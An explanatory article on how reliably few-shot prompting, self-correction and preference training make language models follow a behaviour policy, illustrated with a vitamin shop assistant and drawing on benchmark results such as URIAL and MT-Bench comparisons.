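# Can prompting reliably make a language model follow a chosen behaviour policy? Examples and self-correction compared with preference training

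## What would it mean to steer a model reliably?

A language model is a program that takes an input x, such as a customer's question, and assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The software around it draws one response from that distribution, so the same question can get different answers. The model builds the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each depending on the input and on the tokens before it. Saying that a model "follows" a rule is therefore a claim about how much of the probability falls on responses that comply, and steering a model means changing that probability.

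Developers begin by fitting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. A model with only this training is called a base model. It imitates text well but is a poor assistant. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that the training objective favours imitating whatever the text contains, including insults and falsehoods. The objective also doesn't favour answering questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares how two versions of Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, respond to the same instruction. The base version treated the instruction as a passage to continue, while the instruction-tuned version, which its developers had trained further to follow instructions, answered it.

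### A shop assistant and its policy

A behaviour policy is a stated rule for what a model should answer, what it should decline and how it should do so in different situations. For example, an online shop that sells vitamins might want its chat assistant to answer questions about products but decline to give medical advice. When a message asks for both, the assistant should answer only the permitted part. If a customer asks "How many tablets are in the magnesium bottle?", the assistant should give the number. If the customer asks "Will magnesium stop my migraines?", it should politely decline and suggest asking a pharmacist. If the customer asks "How much magnesium is in each tablet, and can I take it with my blood-pressure pills?", it should give the dose per tablet but no opinion on the pills.

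Real policies are much longer. OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. They should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds an order of authority for settling conflicts between instructions from the company, the developer and the user.

Chatbots follow a policy less reliably when one message involves several of its rules. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 30 fictional companies, put each policy in a chatbot's prompt, and compared messages that involved one rule with messages that involved several. The five models they tested mishandled 2.4 to 4.2% of the single-rule messages and 15.9 to 49.3% of the combined ones. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the longest combined messages produced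 about as many errors as the shortest. Such messages are common, making up 47.6% of 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots.

### Three ways to install it

The easiest method is to put the policy in the prompt. The developer writes the rules into a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation, and may add a few worked examples of good replies, which is called few-shot prompting. This changes the model's input but not its weights. The model now samples from π(y|s,x), where s is the system prompt, and each example raises the probability of replies that resemble it. The developer can rewrite the policy and have it take effect the same day.

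Another method, self-correction, asks the model to criticise and revise its own draft before the customer sees a reply. Self-correction is "intrinsic" if the model gets no outside information about what is wrong, and it uses external feedback if, say, a checking program flags the sentence about blood-pressure pills. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models struggle to correct themselves without external feedback, but can often repair an error once they are told where it is. Revision also requires at least one extra call to the model for every reply.

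Preference training changes the model's weights. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same message, one better and one worse, and training raises the probability of the better kind of reply relative to the worse. For the shop, the better reply to the magnesium question gives the dose and declines the rest, while the worse one answers everything. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the classic method, outlined in *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), they then train a separate reward model to predict people's judgements and adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. With either method, the policy no longer has to be in the prompt, but changing it means training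 the model again.

### Four measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as separate from average performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to AI agents. They asked whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with reworded prompts, signals when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. For a behaviour policy, it makes sense to measure four things.

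Mean adherence is the share of replies that comply, averaged over customers' messages and the model's sampled replies. Most papers report this number, which depends heavily on the mix of messages. It can also miss damage to other behaviour. For example, a shop that adds a stern rule about medical advice might find its assistant reluctant to read out an ingredients list. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts along chosen dimensions such as formality or length. Much of the change was in dimensions nobody had asked about, even for the best model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B.

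Adherence under the worst wording is the lowest score across system prompts that express the same policy in different words. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, reporting results for the best, worst and average prompt template on each task. The worst score is worth reporting separately because a developer usually writes one prompt and can't tell without testing whether its wording works well. Rabanser's team found that agents handled broken tools fairly well but that many remained sensitive to a plain paraphrase of the task, roughly the opposite of what one would expect.

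Spread across models is the gap between the highest and lowest adherence when different models receive the same policy. Liu and colleagues compared nine models using the same prompt template, and found that GPT-5.5 mishandled 15.9% of combined messages and DeepSeek-V3.2 mishandled 49.3%. A prompt tuned on one model also may not suit another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best training template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

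Persistence is how well a model follows a policy later in a conversation compared with at the start. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, kept to 88.7% of its active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. *SEQUOR* (2026) followed conversations for 50 turns and found smaller declines, of up to 12% in three of its test conditions. Models can also break constraints they remember. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite could still state its constraints when asked, but under pressure from the user it broke them in 42% of runs at the first turn and 79% at the second. Under the same pressure, GPT-5.4 never broke its constraints in more than about 21% of runs.

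### Why 95% is less than it sounds

Suppose the shop's assistant complies with probability 0.95 on each reply, independently of the others. The chance of 20 compliant replies in a row is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so nearly two in three 20-reply conversations would contain a breach. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with accuracy p per step, the chance of making no errors falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 95% compliance, that chance drops below one half on the 14th reply, and at 99% on the 69th. To have a 90% chance of getting through 20 replies without a breach, the assistant would need to comply about 99.5% of the time.

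Independence is usually a false assumption, partly because conversations differ in difficulty. Suppose one customer in twenty talks only about medication, and the assistant fails every time with that customer and never with the others. Mean adherence is still 95%, but now 95% of conversations have no failures and the assistant fails throughout the other 5%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent built on GPT-5 that attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, a 78% chance of at least one success would imply a success rate of about 14% per attempt, and the agent would almost never succeed ten times out of ten.

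One breach of the policy can also lead to more, because the assistant's earlier replies become part of the input for the next one. Sinha's team tested this by planting errors in the history of a simple arithmetic task. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70 to 90% of the errors in its multi-turn tests to the model's own previous responses.

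The pattern holds for behaviour as well as arithmetic. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against a code that forbids such things as flattery and posing as a human, and continued 270 conversations with a simulated user. When the opening reply had broken a requirement, about 68% of replies at each later turn broke it again, compared with 26 to 31% when the opening reply had complied. Replies in the same conversation were therefore far from independent, although some of the gap must come from the topics, since a message that invites flattery once will probably invite it again. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemini Flash) are also no longer new.

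Adherence can also drift during a conversation. If it falls evenly from 95% on the first reply to 85% on the twentieth, the chance that all twenty replies follow the policy is about 12%, rather than the 36% implied by a constant 95%. The per-reply rate can therefore mislead in either direction, so it is safer to measure adherence over whole conversations.

### Refusing everything, and pleasing everyone

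Adherence needs a separate score for each kind of message, because a single score can hide complete failure on one kind. An assistant that refuses every message would score 100% on a test made only of medical questions. On real traffic it would be useless, and it would break the shop's policy nearly every time, because the policy also requires answering product questions. The opposite failure is easier to miss. If 80% of messages are about products, 10% are medical and 10% are mixed, an assistant that answers everything scores 80% without ever following the restriction on medical advice.

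*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that a system prompt changes how readily a model refuses more than it improves the model's ability to tell which requests it should refuse. A stricter prompt may therefore reduce breaches on medical questions but increase refusals on product questions. In the failures that Liu's team collected, the chatbot usually either gave forbidden content or withheld information it should have provided, though some replies opened with a refusal and then gave the forbidden content anyway.

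Reliable steering is also different from general chat quality. A warm, detailed and accurate answer about magnesium and blood-pressure pills would breach the policy, even though most readers might prefer it to a partial refusal. High scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee that a model will follow a policy either. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra outperform Grok 4.7 on such benchmarks, but in the *EUDAIMONIA* tests they failed 28.6% and 19.2% of the checks, compared with 13.8% for Grok. A model can also sound right while acting wrongly. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a persona, such as a vegan, and checked what they put in a shopping cart. The best model stayed in character on 84.7% of tasks overall, but when the same task was presented as a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models passed all four versions only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time.

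### The trouble with model judges

Someone has to decide whether each reply complies, and when there are thousands of replies, the judge is usually another language model. Developers commonly check such a judge by how often it agrees with people, but agreement can be high even if the judge catches no violations. If 95% of the shop's replies comply, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect human labeller 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is how often the judge and the person actually agree and p_e is how often they would agree by luck alone. Kappa is zero for the judge that approves everything. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on a standard set of chat comparisons and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They also found that two judges,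 Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts on every run while clearly favouring answers in a particular position, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that newer judges are much less sensitive to the order of answers. Swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts, beyond those expected by chance, for judges released in 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. An emotional tone still swayed the newer judges, and they marked down a better answer if it contained an invented citation or padding. These tests compared two answers side by side. A policy check normally looks at one reply, so order doesn't matter there, but there is no obvious reason why tone would stop mattering.

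A model judge's agreement with people depends heavily on how the developer puts the question. The judge that Liu's team used agreed with human labels on 56.5% of replies when given the company's full policy, and on 80.5% when given a short list of what each reply had to provide and avoid. Even with the list, it missed 30.4% of the errors that people had found and rarely flagged a good reply, so the error rates from that study are probably too low. Refusals seem especially hard to label. In the system-prompt study, one small model judged replies using three versions of a prompt, and its verdicts were unanimous for 80.2% of the replies labelled as compliance and 62.3% of those labelled as refusals.

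Judges also differ in strictness. On identical *EUDAIMONIA* replies, Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4, although the two judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order. Comparisons under one judge are therefore much more reliable than absolute rates or comparisons between papers that used different judges. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. All the judges on a panel can therefore agree on a wrong verdict, so a person still has to read a sample of the replies.

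## How much behaviour can a few examples in the prompt produce?

To get a certain behaviour from a base model, a developer has to supply text that the behaviour would naturally continue. With few-shot prompting, the vitamin shop could open its prompt with three short exchanges in which an assistant reads out a dose and declines to discuss the customer's medication, then add the new customer's question and leave the answer blank. The prompt contains no explicit rule, so the model has to infer from the three exchanges what sort of document it is completing.

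### Examples as evidence

This can be treated as a problem in probability. Suppose the text could belong to one of two kinds of document: transcripts of an assistant that follows the shop's policy, or anything else. Before any examples, the model gives the first kind certain odds, called the prior odds. Each example multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the example is in a policy-following transcript than in other text. After n examples with the same ratio:

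posterior odds = prior odds × L^n

Say L is 5 and the prior odds are 1:1,000. Three examples multiply the odds by 125, which gives a probability of about 11%. Five examples multiply them by 3,125, which gives about 76%. If the prior odds are 1:10 instead, three examples give about 93%. The same prompt can therefore fail on one model and work on another that started closer to the target.

With starting odds of 1:1000, the formula gives 98.7% adherence after seven examples and 99.7% after eight. If the formula holds, a prompt of a few hundred words could give the shop the 99.5% adherence it needs for twenty-reply conversations.

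Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed the first theory of this kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words follow which. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes this as "locating" a concept that the model already has, with the questions, answers and format all providing evidence.

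In the theory, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. A likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the right concept gives r = −ln 5, or about −1.6. Real prompts complicate this because they string together unrelated examples in a way ordinary documents don't. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still arrives at the right answer, given enough examples, if each example adds more information about the concept than the joins between examples take away. Longer examples help because they carry more information per join.

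### Where the arithmetic fails

The order of the examples in a prompt can affect accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained small models on synthetic text and found that rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In some settings, a few examples led to lower accuracy than none, which they attributed to the distracting structure of the prompt. Accuracy recovered as they added more examples.

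A bigger problem is that the theory assumes the target concept was in the training data. When Xie and colleagues tested the small models on concepts that weren't, learning from examples failed. In the formula, the prior odds were zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The shop's policy is probably not that unusual, since the internet has plenty of polite refusals and product descriptions. It is less clear whether a model can combine the two when answering a single question. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might handle some new concepts by recombining familiar parts, but they didn't show it.

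The theorem also covers only the single most probable answer. That is enough when the task is to name a nationality, but an assistant that samples its replies needs almost all of the probability to fall on compliant ones. Even if the most probable reply is compliant, the other replies combined could be more probable.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the theory into a curve that they could fit to real models. In their simplest version there are two kinds of text, with prior probabilities ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, and these give the desired next example probabilities P⁺ and P⁻. After n examples, the predicted probability of the desired behaviour is

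(ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)) / (ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn))

K measures how efficiently the model uses each example. If K is 0.5, six examples have the same effect as three would at K = 1. As n grows, the expression approaches P⁺, which can be well below 1. So if the assistants in the best-fitting kind of text follow the policy only 90% of the time, a thousand examples will settle which kind of text the model imitates, but the model will still follow the policy only 90% of the time.

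Arora and colleagues fitted the curve to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). It fitted about as well as three other curves that involve no Bayesian reasoning, so they don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey from 2023, lists several later theories that relax Xie's assumptions, so the general idea doesn't depend on them. The Bayesian account is best used as a guide to what to look for. In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning seemed mostly to change the prior odds of different behaviours and to have little effect on what the model could learn from examples.

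### From fourteen conversations to three examples

Before ChatGPT was released, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out to make a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They began with prompting alone, the simplest method that might work. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. The team placed these before every query to Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

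The prompt helped larger models more than smaller ones. On about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, the prompt made larger models pick the better answer more often. They also improved on questions about harm, even though none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing anything. The prompt made small models worse at writing code, presumably because it confused them, but the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved. People who chatted with the models preferred those given the full prompt to those given a single conversation.

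Picking the better of two written answers is much easier than writing one, so these results are weak evidence of how often the assistant would have complied in use. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have significant limits as a way to align models, because a prompted model might only imitate the kind of honest person found in its training data. It could then falsely imply, for example, that it was able to book a flight.

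They also explained why a prompt isn't just a cheap form of training. If the prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, the model expects 64 next. If the developer trains the model on that list instead, it becomes more likely to produce lists of that kind, but it has no reason to open with 64. Prompting asks what would follow this text, while training changes what text the model expects in general. (They also found a way to train a model to act as though the prompt were there, which saves the space.)

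Two years later, Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on just 1,000 example answers and got a surprisingly good assistant. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when answering users. If that is right, a good prompt might produce a similar assistant without further training.

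Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis token by token. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 queries, then checked what the base model would have written next at each position, given the query and the tuned model's answer so far. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences came early in the answer, and many involved stylistic words such as "Hello", "Thank" or "However".

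Tuning can change only a small share of a reply's tokens and still determine whether the reply follows a behaviour policy. The tokens that changed most often included "cannot", "sorry" and others that begin a refusal. When a customer asks whether magnesium will stop their migraines, the choice between "I'm sorry" and "Magnesium can" largely determines whether the reply follows the policy. The comparison also didn't test how the base model would continue after a bad start of its own, because it was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun well.

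Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing general rules about being helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three example answers. They wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. In one example, a user asked how to torture a friend who had stolen money, and the answer was a refusal that included some sympathy and better ideas.

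GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 test instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the version that its developers had fine-tuned. Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after full preference training. The weaker Llama-2-7b scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its tuned version's 4.47 but far above the 2.90 it scored with no examples. With plain examples that lacked the special style, it scored only 3.18. Using a different set of three examples barely changed Mistral's score.

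Lin and colleagues' results suggested that, for ordinary chat with a strong base model, three good examples in the prompt could replace further training. They didn't recommend abandoning that training, and said it might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

### What happened on a standard test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) checked this on more models and on MT-Bench, a test that Lin's team hadn't designed. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing and coding. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. The table shows scores for six of the nine base models that Zhao and colleagues compared, each with the URIAL prompt, and for the developer's tuned version of each model.

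| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | URIAL, average | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn | Tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 | 7.37 | 7.03 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.31 | 6.39 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 5.75 | 8.29 | 7.42 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 | 8.96 | 8.51 | 8.74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 7.71 | 8.78 | 8.25 | 8.52 |
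| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |

The tuned version had the higher average for all nine models. On the first turn alone, URIAL scored higher with two of them, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Lin's team had reported that URIAL beat tuning on the same two models, so the original result was real but didn't carry over to the others.

URIAL's results also didn't improve as base models got better. Llama-3-70B is stronger than Llama-2-70B, but it scored lower with URIAL, 6.40 against 7.11, while the score for the tuned versions rose from 7.20 for Llama-2 to 8.74 for Llama-3. This is evidence against the suggestion by Lin's team that tuning matters less when the base model is strong.

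Part of the gap comes from skill rather than behaviour, because developers' tuning also includes a lot of practice at mathematics and code. The prompted Llama-3-70B scored only 3.80 on mathematics, compared with 7.35 for the tuned version. But this can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4's base version with URIAL came fairly close to the tuned version on mathematics (5.98 against 6.80) and fell far behind on the humanities (5.93 against 9.95). A base model that can nearly match its tuned version at mathematics presumably knows enough to discuss history. MT-Bench contains no behaviour policy, so all these scores are only indirect evidence about adherence.

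### How much of it was the examples?

A few examples in the prompt contribute less than one would think, at least for one model. Lin's team had generated text at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, with a penalty for repeating words. Zhao and colleagues tried the same settings on the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 without any examples, and it scored 6.61 on the first turn. Adding URIAL raised the score only to 7.00.

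The settings mattered much more for the base model without examples than for the others, and its score depended heavily on temperature. With URIAL, the score held steady in most settings but fell when the software sampled from the model's full distribution. The tuned model did about equally well throughout. This fits the limitation in Xie's theorem, which guarantees only that the best answer will be the most probable one. That is enough at temperature 0, but at higher temperatures the probability of the other answers matters too. Tuning seems to move most of that probability onto good answers, and a few examples seem to move less of it.

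Nearly all of the URIAL prompt's benefit to Mistral's scores came from its examples, and its rules made no clear difference. That isn't too surprising for a base model, but it suggests that a written policy is a poor way to steer one.

Zhao's team then tampered with the examples to see what the model was getting from them. These are the first-turn scores with the three URIAL examples:

| What the prompt contained | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
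|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers swapped among the questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions in the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Answers without questions worked nearly as well as complete examples, which suggests that the models were mainly picking up a style. The match between question and answer still mattered, since mismatched pairs did worse than no examples. Min and colleagues had earlier found that random labels hardly hurt performance on classification tasks, but that doesn't extend to open-ended answers. Adding more mismatched examples could lower scores much further. With six, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 2.13, near the bottom of the scale. This is roughly what the odds formula predicts, because each mismatched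 pair is further evidence that the document is one in which answers don't fit their questions.

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied style by measuring how much a single example changed a base model's scores, first as written and then after GPT-4o had rewritten it. For ordinary questions and answers, a longer, friendlier and better-organised version raised the average gain from 0.18 to 1.02 points, but it did almost nothing for safety. Improving safety required an example of a refusal. Examples of refused requests raised safety scores by 1.93 points as written, and by 2.19 when GPT-4o rewrote them to decline first and then give useful advice. When GPT-4o instead rewrote the same examples for length, tone or structure, the gain fell to between 0.04 and 0.31.

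That last result suggests that a developer who edits the shop's examples to read better could lose the behaviour they were meant to show. It also suggests that each part of a policy needs its own example, including one that answers half a question and declines the rest. By choosing and restyling examples this way, Hua and colleagues improved on the best earlier prompt, but only from 4.34 to 4.56 out of 5 on the test Lin's team built.

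### More examples, or training on them

Newer base models have room for many more than three examples. Zhao and colleagues tried as many as 50 on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 on Llama-3.1-8B, taking them from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers that GPT-4-Turbo had written. First-turn scores rose over the first 10 to 30 examples and then stopped rising. With more than 100, Llama's scores declined slightly.

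A separate test showed the same thing. It measured how often a model's answers to 805 questions beat GPT-4-Turbo's, after correcting for length. Llama-3.1-8B won 3% of comparisons with no examples, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. Nearly all the improvement came from the first ten examples, and the model still lost most comparisons with fifty.

So reliable behaviour is harder to get from examples than the formula suggests. After about ten good examples, the model has probably inferred that it should write helpful, well-organised answers. More examples strengthen that inference without improving the answers, much as Arora's curve levels off at P⁺.

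Choosing examples carefully helped somewhat more than adding more of them. Zhao's team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the one that gave the highest score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more rounds raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. Some of this improvement may be specific to MT-Bench, because the team used that test to choose the examples. On the 805-question test, the same fourth example helped Llama but slightly hurt Mistral.

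A developer with a handful of good examples could train on them instead of putting them in the prompt. Zhao's team compared the two options by fine-tuning the same base models on 3 to 4,000 SkillMix examples. For Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. This is the strongest evidence in favour of prompting. For a developer who has only twenty good exchanges and cares only about the first reply, putting them in the prompt works at least as well as training on them.

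The quality of the examples mattered for both prompting and training. Examples from Evol-Instruct, a larger and less carefully made set, gave clearly worse results than the same number from SkillMix.

The two methods affect the model differently, even when the scores match. Zhao's team compared the next-token probabilities of the base version of Mistral with those of the prompted and fine-tuned versions over 25 sample answers. The URIAL prompt changed the probabilities a lot for the first few tokens and hardly at all for the rest. Fine-tuning, even on three examples, changed them throughout the answer. If a prompt mostly affects how a reply begins, it may be better at producing an opening refusal than at keeping forbidden advice out of later paragraphs. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and 25 answers is a small sample.

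### The second reply

The largest gaps in the MT-Bench table are on the second turn. With URIAL, GPT-4's base version trailed the tuned version by 1 point on the first turn and by 4 on the second. Lin's team had said URIAL could handle conversations, but their evidence was a case study.

As Zhao and colleagues added more single-turn examples to the prompt, second-turn scores dropped below those of the base model with no prompt. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised second-turn scores, even though they contained no follow-up questions. A prompt full of one-question exchanges probably signals that conversations contain only one question, so the model treats the follow-up as a new query in the same style. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models something more general about answering people.

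A fairly easy partial fix is to use examples that contain a follow-up. Zhao's team had GPT-4o add a second question and answer to each example.

| Second-turn score | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL with single-turn examples | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two-turn examples | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three labelled two-turn examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
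| Tuned version | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best of these prompts closed slightly less than half of the gap for Mistral and slightly more than half for Llama. The label, a line telling the model that multi-turn examples followed, improved Mistral's score by 0.43 points. Six two-turn examples worked no better than three. The shop should therefore include at least one example in which the customer responds to a refusal with "But surely a small dose is fine?" and the assistant politely declines again. This experiment doesn't show whether the improvement seen over two turns would last for twenty.

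### Examples for models that are already tuned

Most developers today use a model that somebody else has already tuned rather than a base model, and the same examples can make a tuned model perform worse. When Zhao's team gave the URIAL prompt to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model's first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 and its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48. Given example questions without answers, it sometimes tried to answer all of them at once, and its score dropped to 4.29.

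This makes sense if tuning has already raised the prior odds of acting as an assistant. General examples of assistant behaviour, such as URIAL's, then have little to add, and they can pull the model towards a worse style than the one it had. Examples could still be useful on a tuned model if they show it a rule it has never seen, as the shop's would.

### Newer base models

The models in Zhao's comparison date from 2023 and 2024. Since then, researchers have tended to ask more broadly how much they must add to a base model to get a given behaviour. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure this in bits. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. Prompts, extra weights and training examples all count as part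 of the program. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many hard tasks.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so researchers looked for short ones that worked, using SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But the best scores from a model with only pretraining typically required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores.

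This partly reconciles Lin's results with Zhao's. The ability may well be in the base model, consistent with the hypothesis, but drawing all of it out can take much more information than a prompt holds. The URIAL prompt is about 670 words, or roughly four kilobytes. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues could show only that certain programs are long enough, and someone may find shorter ones that work.

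Refusals may be among the easier behaviours to elicit. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the superficial part of what a model learns in alignment from the rest, and gave only that part to a base model. That part was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but left a gap on mathematics and on questions that invite common misconceptions. For the shop, this suggests that a plain refusal is easy to get, while working out which half of a mixed question to answer is probably harder.

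Base models also differ in their starting behaviour. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) found that Qwen3 base models already wrote organised, step-by-step responses and kept to a persona, while Llama-3 base models tended to repeat the prompt or themselves. This comparison comes from reading sample answers, not scoring them, but it is what one would expect if Qwen3 started at odds of something like 1:10 and Llama-3 at 1:1000.

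## Why does the same prompt work on one model and fail on another?

The prior odds that a prompt has to overcome can depend on a model's size, its training after pretraining and its family (a series of models from one developer with similar designs and data). The prompt's wording, format and order of examples also matter, and their effects differ from model to model. Two models usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the most useful experiments hold as many factors fixed as possible.

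### One task in many wordings

Sadrieh and Štefánik ran an experiment of this kind in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They tested a small and a larger base model from each of two families on 11 datasets, mostly classification and short-answer tasks. Each dataset had 5 to 15 templates, which are different wordings of the same task. For example, with one template the model reads that someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked and has to give the most plausible cause, while with another it has to give the more likely continuation of the sentence. The score, Rouge-L, measures how closely the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1.

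They compared four worked examples in the prompt with supervised fine-tuning on 48 other datasets, using either one template per dataset or several. The table gives the average score over all templates and the score with the worst one.

| Base model | Four examples, average | Four examples, worst | Trained on one template, average | Trained on one template, worst | Trained on varied templates, average | Trained on varied templates, worst |
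|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.457 | 0.296 | 0.514 | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.660 | 0.469 | 0.634 | 0.416 | 0.653 | 0.462 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.192 | 0.056 | 0.479 | 0.210 | 0.534 | 0.363 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.645 | 0.493 |

The prompted Qwen3 8B scored far higher than the prompted Llama 3.1 8B, although the two are the same size. The examples helped Llama more, but it started much lower. With no examples, Qwen averaged 0.434 and Llama 0.060, largely because Llama didn't follow the format specified in the prompt.

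Prompting with examples beat single-template training only on Qwen3 8B. There it also came close to training on varied templates, slightly beating the version in the table but falling short of one that shuffled all the templates together, which averaged 0.668 with a worst score of 0.485. The comparison somewhat favoured prompting, because the examples came from the test tasks, which the trained models had never seen.

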